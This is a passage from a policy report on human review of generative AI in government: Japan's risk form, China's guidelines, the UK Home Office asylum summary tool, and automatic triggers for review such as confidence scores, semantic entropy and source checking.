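The guideline is "Normative", which means national ministries must follow it. It does not cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information. The Digital Agency only invites local governments to consult it where necessary, so a city could run a chatbot without following the rules that a ministry using the same software would have to follow. The guideline also gives residents no right to have an official check an answer.

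### Three questions about each project

The official who plans a project fills in a short form with three questions:

- Could a mistake in the output have a serious effect? This covers work that affects basic rights, safety or property, and work that requires a professional qualification.
- Who will use the system: the general public, outsiders who can judge the output themselves, or government staff?
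- Will someone judge whether the output is appropriate before using it?

If a mistake could be serious, the project is likely to be high-risk, whatever the other answers are. Opening a system to the general public also seems to be enough. The 2025 test counted all outside users as members of the public, so any project with outside users was high-risk. According to the Digital Agency's slides on the revision, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), the agency relaxed this only for outsiders who know enough about AI or the work to judge the output. In the remaining cases, the rating depends on the third question.

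The Digital Agency gives three examples:

| Use | Could a mistake be serious? | Users | Does someone judge the output? | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output that affects an official procedure and could force a company to stop operating | Yes | Any | Makes no difference | Possibly high |
| Software that writes and sends email replies by itself | No | Staff of one ministry | No | High |
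| A search tool that summarises services and leads registered users to the right page | No | Outsiders able to judge | Yes | Low |

The email example shows that the lack of a check alone can make a project high-risk. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), an earlier set of slides, explains that under the original test a ministry could use unchecked output and still get a low rating if the work was minor and no other ministry used the system. The agency dropped this exception because the test would now cover agents and image generation, and the agency could not say in general what their unchecked output might do.

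The original form also let planners answer "undecided", which led to the same result as the riskier answer. The new form drops that option, so planners answer based on what they expect to happen. A planner who has not yet arranged for anyone to check the output can say that somebody will, and may get a low rating. Canada's questionnaire has a similar flaw because it scores unknown risks as low.

On the Japanese form, planning to have officials check the output does not lower the rating when mistakes could be serious. In the United States, an agency can argue that a use is not high-impact because an official makes the actual decision. The Japanese form rules out that argument for work that affects basic rights.

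For less serious work, the rating can depend on a promise that officials will check the output, much as the American label can. If officials later approve drafts without reading them, the form will still show that someone judges the output. The ministry must report a system that becomes potentially high-risk after launch, but someone would first have to notice that officials had stopped reading the drafts. The Digital Agency suggests sampling prompts and outputs from the logs, which can reveal bad answers but not how carefully an official read them.

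### Who looks at a high-risk project

Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who uses the form as a guide but makes the final decision on the risk level. If a project is likely to be high-risk, the officer must report it to a government-wide advisory board of AI experts. The report covers the project's purpose, its safeguards and how the ministry will maintain quality after launch. Officers who are unsure about the risk level can consult a help desk at the Digital Agency.

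The board assesses the project and recommends ways to reduce the risk. It can also request a report on a project that the officer has rated low-risk. But the guideline does not empower the board to block projects, and its stated policy is to support high-risk projects that would improve administration, provided they have suitable safeguards.

The form is therefore a system-level trigger that sends a project to experts, normally before launch. It does not send individual answers to an official, so even a high-risk chatbot could answer thousands of people without anyone reading its replies first.

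After a major update to the underlying model, the staff who run the system must check its quality before users get the new version. The chief AI officer must also report serious incidents to the board, such as when someone loses out by relying on a false answer. The report may protect other users, but it comes too late to prevent the first person's loss.

### What staff have to check

Each chief AI officer must base the ministry's own rules on a template for staff, which includes rules about individual outputs. Under the template, an official who uses an output is responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. The official must check its accuracy and factual basis as far as the risk requires, and must be able to explain any decision based on it. An official who is unsure whether to use an output should not use it.

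This comes close to requiring review of everything that staff use, but the template does not require an official to read the whole file behind a summary. A caseworker could check every sentence against the page it cites and still miss a doctor's letter that the summary left out.

The Digital Agency's guideline has fewer specific rules for agents. If a ministry lets staff build their own, it must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging the output, or make staff report them before use. Suppose an official builds and reports an agent that deletes duplicate applications. The ministry would know about the agent, but the guideline would not require a person to approve each deletion, which Singapore's framework recommends.

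### A subsidy chatbot in Japan

Suppose a ministry plans a chatbot that tells residents whether they qualify for a heating subsidy. The planner should answer yes to the first question, because a wrong answer could cost someone money and the guideline includes effects on property. This applies even though the chatbot only gives information and an official decides on applications, because a resident may never apply if the chatbot wrongly tells them they don't qualify.

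Even without the first question, the chatbot would probably be high-risk because the general public would use it. The ministry might try to avoid that rating by making residents register, since the agency treats registered users as able to judge the output in its search example. But the search tool leads people to a page where they can read about the service, and registering on a website does not help anyone spot a mistake in an eligibility rule.

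The chief AI officer would then report the chatbot to the advisory board. The ministry would normally have to make sure users could tell that the answers came from AI, and it should get each user's consent to the terms of use. The Digital Agency proposed terms that rule out any guarantee of accuracy and tell people to check the answers themselves and not rely on the service alone for important decisions. But residents who need the chatbot probably can't reliably check its answers about the subsidy rules.

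The guideline does not require an official to review the answer "You do not qualify." If the chatbot answered 10,000 questions a month and 2,000 of the answers were refusals, checking each refusal for ten minutes would take 333 hours, twice what the invented welfare office can spare. Stopping the chatbot from giving refusals would take much less staff time. It could instead list the conditions that the resident does not seem to meet and still offer the application form, leaving any refusal to an official.

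### China's supporting role for AI models

China's rules are in the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, issued in October 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. The guidelines are meant for government departments at every level, including city and county offices.

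The guidelines are mainly advice. They are presented as a "basic reference", although many provisions use the word "shall". Departments have firmer duties under other rules the guidelines cite, such as China's interim measures on generative AI services. These duties include registering algorithms and assessing security.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's guidelines list 13 possible uses, from answering residents' questions to drafting documents and predicting natural disasters. The administration tells departments to keep models in a "supportive" role. For example, a model may recommend how to handle an enforcement case or give an opinion on a project proposal. This suggests that officials make the decisions, but the guidelines do not expressly require it or specify who is responsible for a wrong decision. The administration also tells departments to assign safety duties to everyone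 involved in handling data, training models and using them. The Japanese template is clearer because it makes officials responsible for choosing to use an output.

The guidelines are stricter about checking content. Departments must have a content review process when a model serves the public or businesses. Human review is only one of the suitable measures they can choose, which also include automatic controls on generated text and comparing the answers of several models. A department could therefore rely on two models that agree, but both would be wrong if they used the same outdated page.

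Content review must also catch illegal, harmful and sensitive material. A filter designed for this could easily pass a polite answer that gives the wrong income limit.

The guidelines do not name any event that requires a person to review a case, such as a refusal, a complaint or a conflict between two records. The closest provision tells departments to decide which questions a model should refuse to answer. A department could send those questions to an official, but the guidelines do not require it. They also encourage departments to explore agents, without requiring approval before risky actions.

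### The same chatbot in China

The subsidy chatbot matches the first use on the Chinese list, answering the public's questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China wants these tools to reply in real time, so an official has almost no chance to check an answer before the resident reads it. The department should display a warning about the chatbot's limits, label its output and review its content. It could apparently meet the review requirement with automatic controls and a second model, with staff checking only the logs during regular audits.

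In China, as in Japan, a resident who gives up after a wrong answer never reaches the official the model is supposed to support. The Chinese guidelines also propose tools that match people with policies that could benefit them, which might help someone who has never heard of a subsidy. But a person the tool overlooks gets no message, so they have nothing to question.

Counties and lower levels of government should normally use the same models as the government above them. If a shared chatbot applied the wrong income limit, it could mislead residents in every county that used it. If someone found the error, a single correction could fix it everywhere.

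### How agencies have applied the rules

Japan set up its new structure quickly. According to the OECD, every ministry has appointed a chief AI officer, the advisory board has reviewed quarterly reports since June 2025, and all 25 national ministries had started using generative AI by September 2025. A Digital Agency survey covered in MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* found a lower figure for the same month, about 90% of government agencies, perhaps because it counted different bodies.

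The survey found no reported risk incidents, but this is weak evidence that the checks work, because incidents that nobody notices go unreported. The figures also do not show how many projects ministries rated as high-risk or whether the board's advice changed any of them.

Digital Today reports that Japan's disaster minister, Matsumoto, described how staff drafted a parliamentary answer with Gennai, the government's own AI system. Staff then checked the facts, and the minister reviewed and approved the final text. A minister has a stronger reason to read such a draft carefully than an official who approves a subsidy letter, because political opponents will be listening for mistakes.

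In China, the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, a list of proposed uses, includes a service assistant that should answer more than 90% of questions correctly. The assistant could meet that target and still get nearly one in ten questions wrong. The list shows what one local government wants from these tools, but not how it has applied the national guidelines.

The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, another list of uses, includes a tool that helps staff check medical bills for work injuries by filtering out unrelated charges. The city's description does not specify which of these charges an official must review. If the tool wrongly marked a physiotherapy charge as unrelated and nobody checked, the injured worker might have to pay it.

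## The Home Office asylum summaries

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses generative AI to summarise claimants' interviews. In the 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. The department has not described any such check since it put the tool into general use, and the main safeguard now seems to be the caseworker who reads the summary.

### Two tools

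Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's main interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by the Open Rights Group and a researcher at SOAS University of London.

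The search tool's answers are easier to check than the interview summaries. The country notes are public, and caseworkers have to open the full note before relying on it. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. The interview summaries had no references because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search the transcript for its source.

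### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. It compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
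| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes was a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers logged their own times, so the figures are approximate.

Technical specialists read all the summaries first and removed 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, without a summary. The evaluation does not separate invented facts from missing ones, and the 9% includes only summaries in which the specialists noticed a fault.

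Of the 60 users in the first phase, 26 replied to the survey. Among them, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in them. The sample is too small to say much about caseworkers in general, but these six had doubts about summaries that had already passed a specialist's check.

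### What the quality check could show

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups. It found that similar proportions were "sustained", a term it does not define, and that none of the problems reviewers recorded related to the summaries. It concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

The reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks. According to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, each decision scores from 1 to 5 depending on how serious its errors are, and only the top two scores are satisfactory. A decision can fail even if its outcome is probably correct, so Calibre can reveal poor reasoning as well as wrong results.

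Even so, the check was too weak to support much confidence. The Home Office does not give the sample size. Suppose reviewers had checked every logged case and about half of the decisions were satisfactory, as in the department's routine samples that year. The two groups would still have had to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the check could easily have missed a tool that made one decision in 20 unsatisfactory.

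The specialists had also removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the result applies to the tool combined with a full human check. It is weak evidence of how caseworkers decide when nobody has checked the summary. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards.

### When the tools went into use

The government announced in April 2025 that it would roll out both tools, saving "up to an hour per case", according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. The search tool came first, and Tuckett found that it had reached every decision-making unit by July 2025.

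The summary tool took longer. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) gave January 2026 as the planned date, but on 21 April the Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool was still in development and testing (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). A week later, he gave Parliament contradictory answers on the same day, saying in one that the tool had "not yet been operationalised" and in another that it had become operational on 27 April.

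The second version is almost certainly right, so the summary tool has been in operational use since 27 April 2026. That version gives an exact date, it answers a question an MP asked four days after the other one, and Norris repeated it in a third answer. The first version was probably out of date by the time the department sent it.

Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that some caseworkers had not waited for approved tools and had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse, but a check on the official summaries would not have caught it.

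### What replaced the specialists

In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office prevents caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The department was still "setting out" how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. Norris did not mention anyone checking a summary before a caseworker uses it.

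The pilot had a system-level trigger that sent every summary to a specialist. The department seems to have removed it without adding a case-level trigger. It may have a check it has not made public, but it had an obvious chance to mention one in response to the question.

Keeping the full check might have cancelled out the time the tool saved. The 23-minute saving compares caseworkers' reading times and leaves out the specialists' work. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the department would spend more time overall with the tool than without it. Checking every summary is sensible in a pilot, where the aim is to learn how often the tool fails, but in daily use it would defeat the tool's purpose of saving time.

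The remaining checks are much weaker. Tuckett reports that routine quality sampling covers 2% of decisions. If 9% of summaries were still faulty, caseworkers would receive 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000, and the quality team would review 20 of the 1,000 decisions. On average, about two of those 20 would involve a faulty summary. Because the reviewers would be assessing the decision, they might not look at the summary.

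The tool may have improved since 2024, but when an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris only repeated the pilot's figures. The ICO decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold further information about the evaluation, partly because it concerned the development of government policy.

### How a fact goes missing

Suppose a man says early in his interview that he attended protests against his government. Much later, while answering a question about his family, he mentions that police came to his brother's house with the man's photograph. The summary describes the protests accurately but leaves out the police visit.

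The omission could decide the case. Under UK law, the decision-maker must first determine whether the claimant has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that makes him fear persecution, and then whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would be persecuted if he returned. The photograph is a reason to think that the police are looking for him, and without it he looks like one protester among thousands.

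The summary does not mention the police visit, just as the disability summary did not mention the doctor's letter, so a caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. Page references would not help, because they would lead only to the passages about the protests.

A caseworker who conducted the interview might remember the visit, but a different official sometimes decides the claim. Tuckett also found that caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, so the longer a claim waits, the less likely anyone working on it is to remember the interview.

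Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by three barristers, lists several reasons why a model might drop such a fact. Models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text, and they can miss things a speaker only implies. They may also do worse with cultures poorly represented in their mostly English training data. The barristers rely on general research about AI summaries, not tests of the Home Office tool, but all these problems are plausible in an asylum interview, where people may well describe torture or their sexuality indirectly.

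### The legal opinion and the government's answer

The Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion and published it in March 2026, before the summary tool went live. Its strongest argument is that the law requires the caseworker to personally consider everything relevant to a claim, so it isn't enough for the software to have processed the whole transcript. If a caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out the police visit, they haven't considered all the relevant evidence, and a court could overturn the decision.

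The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if the caseworker properly considers all the source material. They doubt that this happens, because the tool is supposed to save time and they find it hard to see how it could if caseworkers still have to read every page.

The barristers make two further arguments that do not depend on what caseworkers read. They argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions, including after rollout. They also argue that claimants have a right to know about the AI and to see the summary, since claimants are well placed to correct it. The barristers consider the failure to tell claimants "likely to be unlawful". Open Rights Group's headline, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, applies that phrase to the use of AI as a whole, which goes further than the opinion. The opinion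 is legal advice to a client, and a court might disagree with it.

The government's best answer is that a summary cannot hide anything from a caseworker who also reads the original. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers are required to read the original, and an earlier reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in the opinion, said they must read the full transcript. On this view, the summary helps caseworkers find their way around the evidence but does not replace any of it.

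The time saving is compatible with this. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, roughly a minute a page for a 50-page interview. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster, and users described the summary as a refresher. The government can also point out that slow decisions harm claimants. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision.

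But 49 minutes is an average, and it could include caseworkers who read everything and others who hardly opened the transcript. None of the 11 people interviewed after the pilot thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences them, especially when acknowledging it would mean admitting they had broken a rule. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Under that pressure, caseworkers can easily break a rule to read everything, and the summary makes this harder to notice.

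The barristers suggest using technical controls to make caseworkers view the source material, and keeping an audit trail. The Home Office could, for example, block a decision until the caseworker had opened the transcript. This would prevent the worst cases, in which the caseworker never opens the transcript, but it would not ensure that caseworkers read it. According to Norris, the department keeps an auditable log of the questions that caseworkers ask, but he did not mention a log of whether they read the transcripts.

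Alsherif and Deen write that caseworkers do not have to verify AI outputs against the original. This seems to contradict Norris, but both could be right if caseworkers have to read the transcript without comparing the summary with it line by line. They are less fair when they write that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments. Norris said that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots came before the Playbook. That defence is weak because the Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool went into general use.

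Norris said that the department does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this. The policy is consistent, but his explanation does not address the argument that a claimant could correct a faulty summary if told about it.

Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend both tools. That seems excessive for the search tool, because caseworkers can compare its answers with published notes. The case for suspending the summary tool is stronger, at least until the department publishes current error rates or restores some check on the summaries before caseworkers use them.

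### Triggers that could do the job

The Home Office could use a few narrower triggers instead of sending every summary to a specialist.

The simplest trigger would be a claimant's request for a correction. Claimants already have access to the transcript and audio of their interview, so the department could send them the summary as well. The man in the example would probably notice that the police visit was missing. He might need an interpreter or a lawyer to read the summary, and waiting for replies would delay some decisions. Claimants cannot currently make this request because the department does not tell them that a summary exists.

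A mismatch between the summary and the transcript could also trigger review. The software would have to pick out statements about threats, arrests or violence in the transcript and check that each one appears in the summary. If it only checked that each sentence of the summary had support in the transcript, it would find the protests and pass the summary. When a statement is missing, the department could withdraw the summary, as it did in the pilot, so that the caseworker works from the transcript alone.

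Unusual claims need a different trigger, because there is little evidence of how well the tool handles them. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test every group. The department could withhold summaries for rare nationalities or grounds of persecution until specialists had checked enough of those summaries. It would know the nationality and usually the grounds before generating a summary, so this trigger would not depend on the model detecting its own mistakes.

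A pending refusal would probably be the most valuable trigger. Before refusing a claim, the department could have a second official read the whole transcript without seeing the summary. Veterans Affairs Canada already requires a full reading of the file before an official refuses a disability claim. The stakes are higher in asylum because a wrong refusal can send someone back to be tortured.

Even before AI summaries came into general use, the Home Office withdrew many asylum refusals after applicants appealed. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of the main changes since the previous report update* counts 26,067 asylum appeals that ended in 2025. On average, 31% were withdrawn, and in the vast majority of these cases the Home Office had withdrawn its refusal. The AI summaries therefore did not cause the problem, but the figures show that refusals need a better check than they get.

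A second reading might also pay for itself. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. If the second official took 72 minutes and cost £40 an hour, each reading would cost £48. The department would break even if it avoided one appeal for every 83 refusals it checked.

This trigger would miss claims that the department wrongly grants. In 2025 one of its quality teams examined 47 grants and found that 37 had too little evidence to support a decision, according to Tuckett. That was a single small exercise, but it suggests the department should also have someone read the full transcript for a random sample of grants.

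## Detecting triggers automatically

Software can detect a pending asylum refusal as soon as the draft decision exists, because the case system has a field for the outcome. No field records what a summary left out, such as a police visit, so an office can only estimate whether something is missing, which requires different methods from reading a field.

### What software can read and what it must estimate

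| Possible trigger | How software detects it | How detection fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of benefit, refusal or grant | Reads a field in the case system | Someone enters the wrong code |
| Action an agent calls, such as "send" | Reads the command | A permitted command has the same effect |
| Sum of money | Compares the old and new amounts | The software treats a blank as zero |
| Uncertainty | Uses the model's probabilities or answers | The model is confident and wrong |
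| Novelty | Measures the distance from past cases | A new kind of case looks like an old one |
| Whether a right is affected | Looks up the type of decision, or has a model read the file | The right depends on a sentence in a letter |

A fixed rule works for anything software can read. A rule such as "Send every refusal to an official" gives the same result each time for the same file, and staff can test it with a few made-up cases. A language model applying a written rule is less dependable. Bandara and colleagues point out that it can give different results for the same request because its output is partly random.

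Some rights issues can be detected from the type of decision. Stopping a benefit, for example, affects a legal entitlement. Other issues may appear only in the text, such as when a claimant mentions in the middle of a long letter that she never received the invitation to her hearing. A model could search for sentences like that, but the evidence on similar tasks is discouraging. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes across a family's case notes but could not correctly pick out the notes that mattered to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

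Estimating stakes is no easier. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank households by their need for housing support. The rankings barely correlated with official scores and predicted caseworkers' decisions no better than those scores did. The official scores were themselves weak predictors, so the study had no very reliable standard for comparison. Still, it would be unwise to let a model decide that nothing important is at stake, so its estimate should be able to add a review but not cancel one that a fixed rule requires.

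### When a field is missing or wrong

Suppose a rule sends every benefit cut above €100 to an official. If the field for the cut is blank and the software treats it as zero, the letter goes out without review. The office should treat a blank as a reason for review, much as an action is refused by default under Singapore's framework when nobody can approve it. This adds little work only if blanks are rare. If a tenth of the hypothetical welfare office's files lacked the field, the blanks alone would use up its monthly capacity of 1,000 reviews.

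Wrong entries are harder to notice. A caseworker may record a claim as "withdrawn" because the claimant missed a deadline, even though she loses the money just as she would after a refusal. If the model fills in the outcome field itself, one misreading can produce both a wrong letter and a wrong outcome code, which lets the letter go out without review. It is safer to take the outcome from the payment system and compare it with the letter.

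Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose this kind of comparison for medication instructions. A person must review the text if it contradicts the recorded dose or leaves out a known safety warning. The second check catches omissions without needing an estimate. A welfare office could likewise hold back any refusal letter that does not give the deadline for appeal. Such a check works only for content that every letter of that type must include, so it would not find the missing doctor's letter in a disability summary. Jerry and colleagues have built the checks but not yet tested them with users.

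A similar rule is in use on the website of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, where software answers questions about 1,143 official procedures. When a language model writes an answer, the software looks for each sum of money in the official record and, if any is missing, replaces the answer with a standard template. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) reports that the rule stopped all 40 false figures planted to test it.

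Cruz Degante, who designed the system, also explains that a figure that matches the record can still be wrong. It may be the renewal fee when the person asked about a first application, or the record may be out of date or belong to another procedure. Two analysts who had not worked on the system found no invented fees in 40 real answers, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%.

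Rules that check one step at a time also miss forbidden combinations of permitted steps. An agent may be allowed to read a medical report and to email a landlord, but not to email the landlord after reading the report. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore proposes that the software keep track of what an agent has already done in a session. An office could then hold all outgoing messages once the agent had opened a medical file.

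### Asking the model how sure it is

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into a score for the whole. Multiplying them tends to give longer answers lower scores. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each give a score of 36%. An average is therefore usually more useful.

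A model's output probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. If the probability is split between saying that a payment "stops" and saying that it "ends", the score will be lower, although the claimant loses the money either way. Still, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a strong correlation between confidence derived from output probabilities and accuracy.

An office can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested this on work that resembles reading a case file. Six leading models each answered 41 questions three times, using a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models got between 68% and 81% of answers right. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of at least 80.

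A later audit showed that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers. Provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers stated with high confidence to about 50%, which would still make confidence a poor safeguard on its own.

Stated confidence is a poor trigger for review, and how poor depends on the model. Suppose an office had reviewed every answer with a stated confidence below 90. By the original marking, it would have caught 14 of 23 errors by reviewing 37 of the 118 answers for which Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a confidence. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it would have reviewed 5 of 123 answers and caught 4 of 26 errors. An office that keeps the same threshold when it changes models could lose most of its protection without noticing.

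A threshold does not carry over between tasks either. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found GPT-5.6-sol almost perfectly calibrated on that task, with average confidence 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. In Sánchez's document test, the answers that the same model gave with a confidence of at least 90 averaged 98 in confidence but were right 81% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, so an office has to measure calibration on its own letters and repeat the measurement after each change of model.

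### Asking more than once

Another approach is to have the AI answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Software has to compare their meaning, because "your payments end on 1 July" and "you will be paid until 30 June" mean the same thing. The best-known method, semantic entropy, became prominent through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues. It groups answers that have the same meaning, calculates the share *p* of answers in each group, and adds up −*p* × ln *p* across the groups.

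If ten drafts all give 1 July, the entropy is 0. If eight give 1 July and two give 1 August, it is 0.50, and if they split evenly, it is 0.69. This measure improved on token probabilities because differences in wording alone no longer count as uncertainty, but it requires generating each letter ten times.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question reveals guessing, but it misses errors the model makes every time, as when it has learned something false or always misreads a payslip in the same way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several methods find such errors. They put general-knowledge and science questions to four small open models and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They counted an error as consistent if all the samples repeated it.

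The table gives the range of results across the four models and two question sets. Each figure is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Consistent errors | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
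| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy failed partly by definition, because the test selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The other rows are more informative. Token probabilities did little better than chance on consistent errors. The probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity, did much better, even on a question set it had not been trained on. But an office that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see that activity.

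*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how common these errors can be. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers, 50 in each run of a question. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. In a smaller follow-up with Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, the error rate at that level of agreement was 36%.

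Routine letters are much easier than these questions, so an office should expect far fewer errors. The more relevant result is that GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Reviewing the 23% of runs in which it agreed with itself less would have found only about 29% of its errors.

### Checking the draft against the file

Source checking does not rely on the model's confidence. Software divides the draft into claims, searches the file for the passage behind each one, and tests whether the passage supports it. If any claim lacks support, the software sends the letter to an official. Showing the passage next to the claim also speeds up the official's work. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, recommends this for document-based tools.

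A citation alone is weaker protection, because a model can cite a page that does not support its claim. The software therefore has to compare the claim with the page's text, not just confirm that the page exists.

Scoring answers by their consistency with the source detects planted errors very well. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 short answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and scored each one this way. Of the 144 answers with the worst scores, about 142 were wrong, compared with an expected 72 in a random selection. But each answer came with the evidence needed to check it, whereas a welfare file may have a hundred pages, and a letter based on it may combine facts from several of them.

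Source checking is probably an office's best chance of catching a confidently stated fabrication, such as an appointment that never took place. It cannot catch a mistake that is also in the file. For example, the letter to the woman with two part-time jobs agrees with every document in her file, but the file is out of date.

A model often won't indicate that it lacks the information it needs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models given insufficient material tended to answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. A fixed rule would do better, such as requiring an official to review the case when a decision depends on earnings and the latest payslip is more than 60 days old.

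To find omissions, software has to start from the file and check whether the draft includes the important facts, as the Home Office could do with interview transcripts. The models in the child welfare study were bad at judging which facts were important enough to include. A list of things to look for may be good enough for arrests or threats, but it would be much harder to write one that covers everything that might affect a disability claim.

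### A second model as judge

An office can give a model the file and the draft and ask whether the draft is right. The simplest version uses the model that wrote the draft. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with small models, accepting the 80% of answers that looked safest. For one model on a set of science questions, 37% of accepted answers were wrong when a score based on token probabilities selected them, and 27% when self-checking did. On questions designed around common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%. A model that has learned a misconception will usually approve an answer that repeats it.

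A different model may not repeat an error that the first model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that when one open model made a consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, which is why adding a second model improved their results.

Ding's results are less encouraging. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, against about five expected by chance. Sánchez also found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on how the answers were marked. The studies measure different things, and two models can more easily give the same answer to a question with four options than to an open one. A second model is worth having, but its approval is weaker evidence than that of someone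 who has checked independently.

An office should be equally cautious about the judge's own confidence, since *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that models asked directly for their confidence tend to overstate it. The office should also avoid asking the judge only whether the letter is clear and well reasoned, because a clear, well-reasoned letter can still state the wrong income.

### Distance from past cases

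To measure novelty, software converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It flags a new case if its distance from the most similar past cases exceeds a threshold. The novelty check should be separate from the confidence check because models can become more confident on unfamiliar inputs, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025).

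The Tlaxcala website uses similarity scores to recognise questions outside its catalogue, such as those about federal taxes. In a test with 70 such questions, it declined to answer or asked for clarification in 64 cases and wrongly gave a specific answer in 6. The hardest group was 20 questions about state procedures missing from the catalogue, 4 of which got a specific answer. Questions in this group resemble those the system can answer, so similarity scores are a weak signal for them.

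A simple threshold wrongly turned away 38 of 130 people who asked ordinary questions about procedures in the catalogue. The full system, which can ask people what they meant and has extra rules for this website, turned away 4. But in real use, 16 of the 30 people who received a menu of possible meanings left without choosing one.

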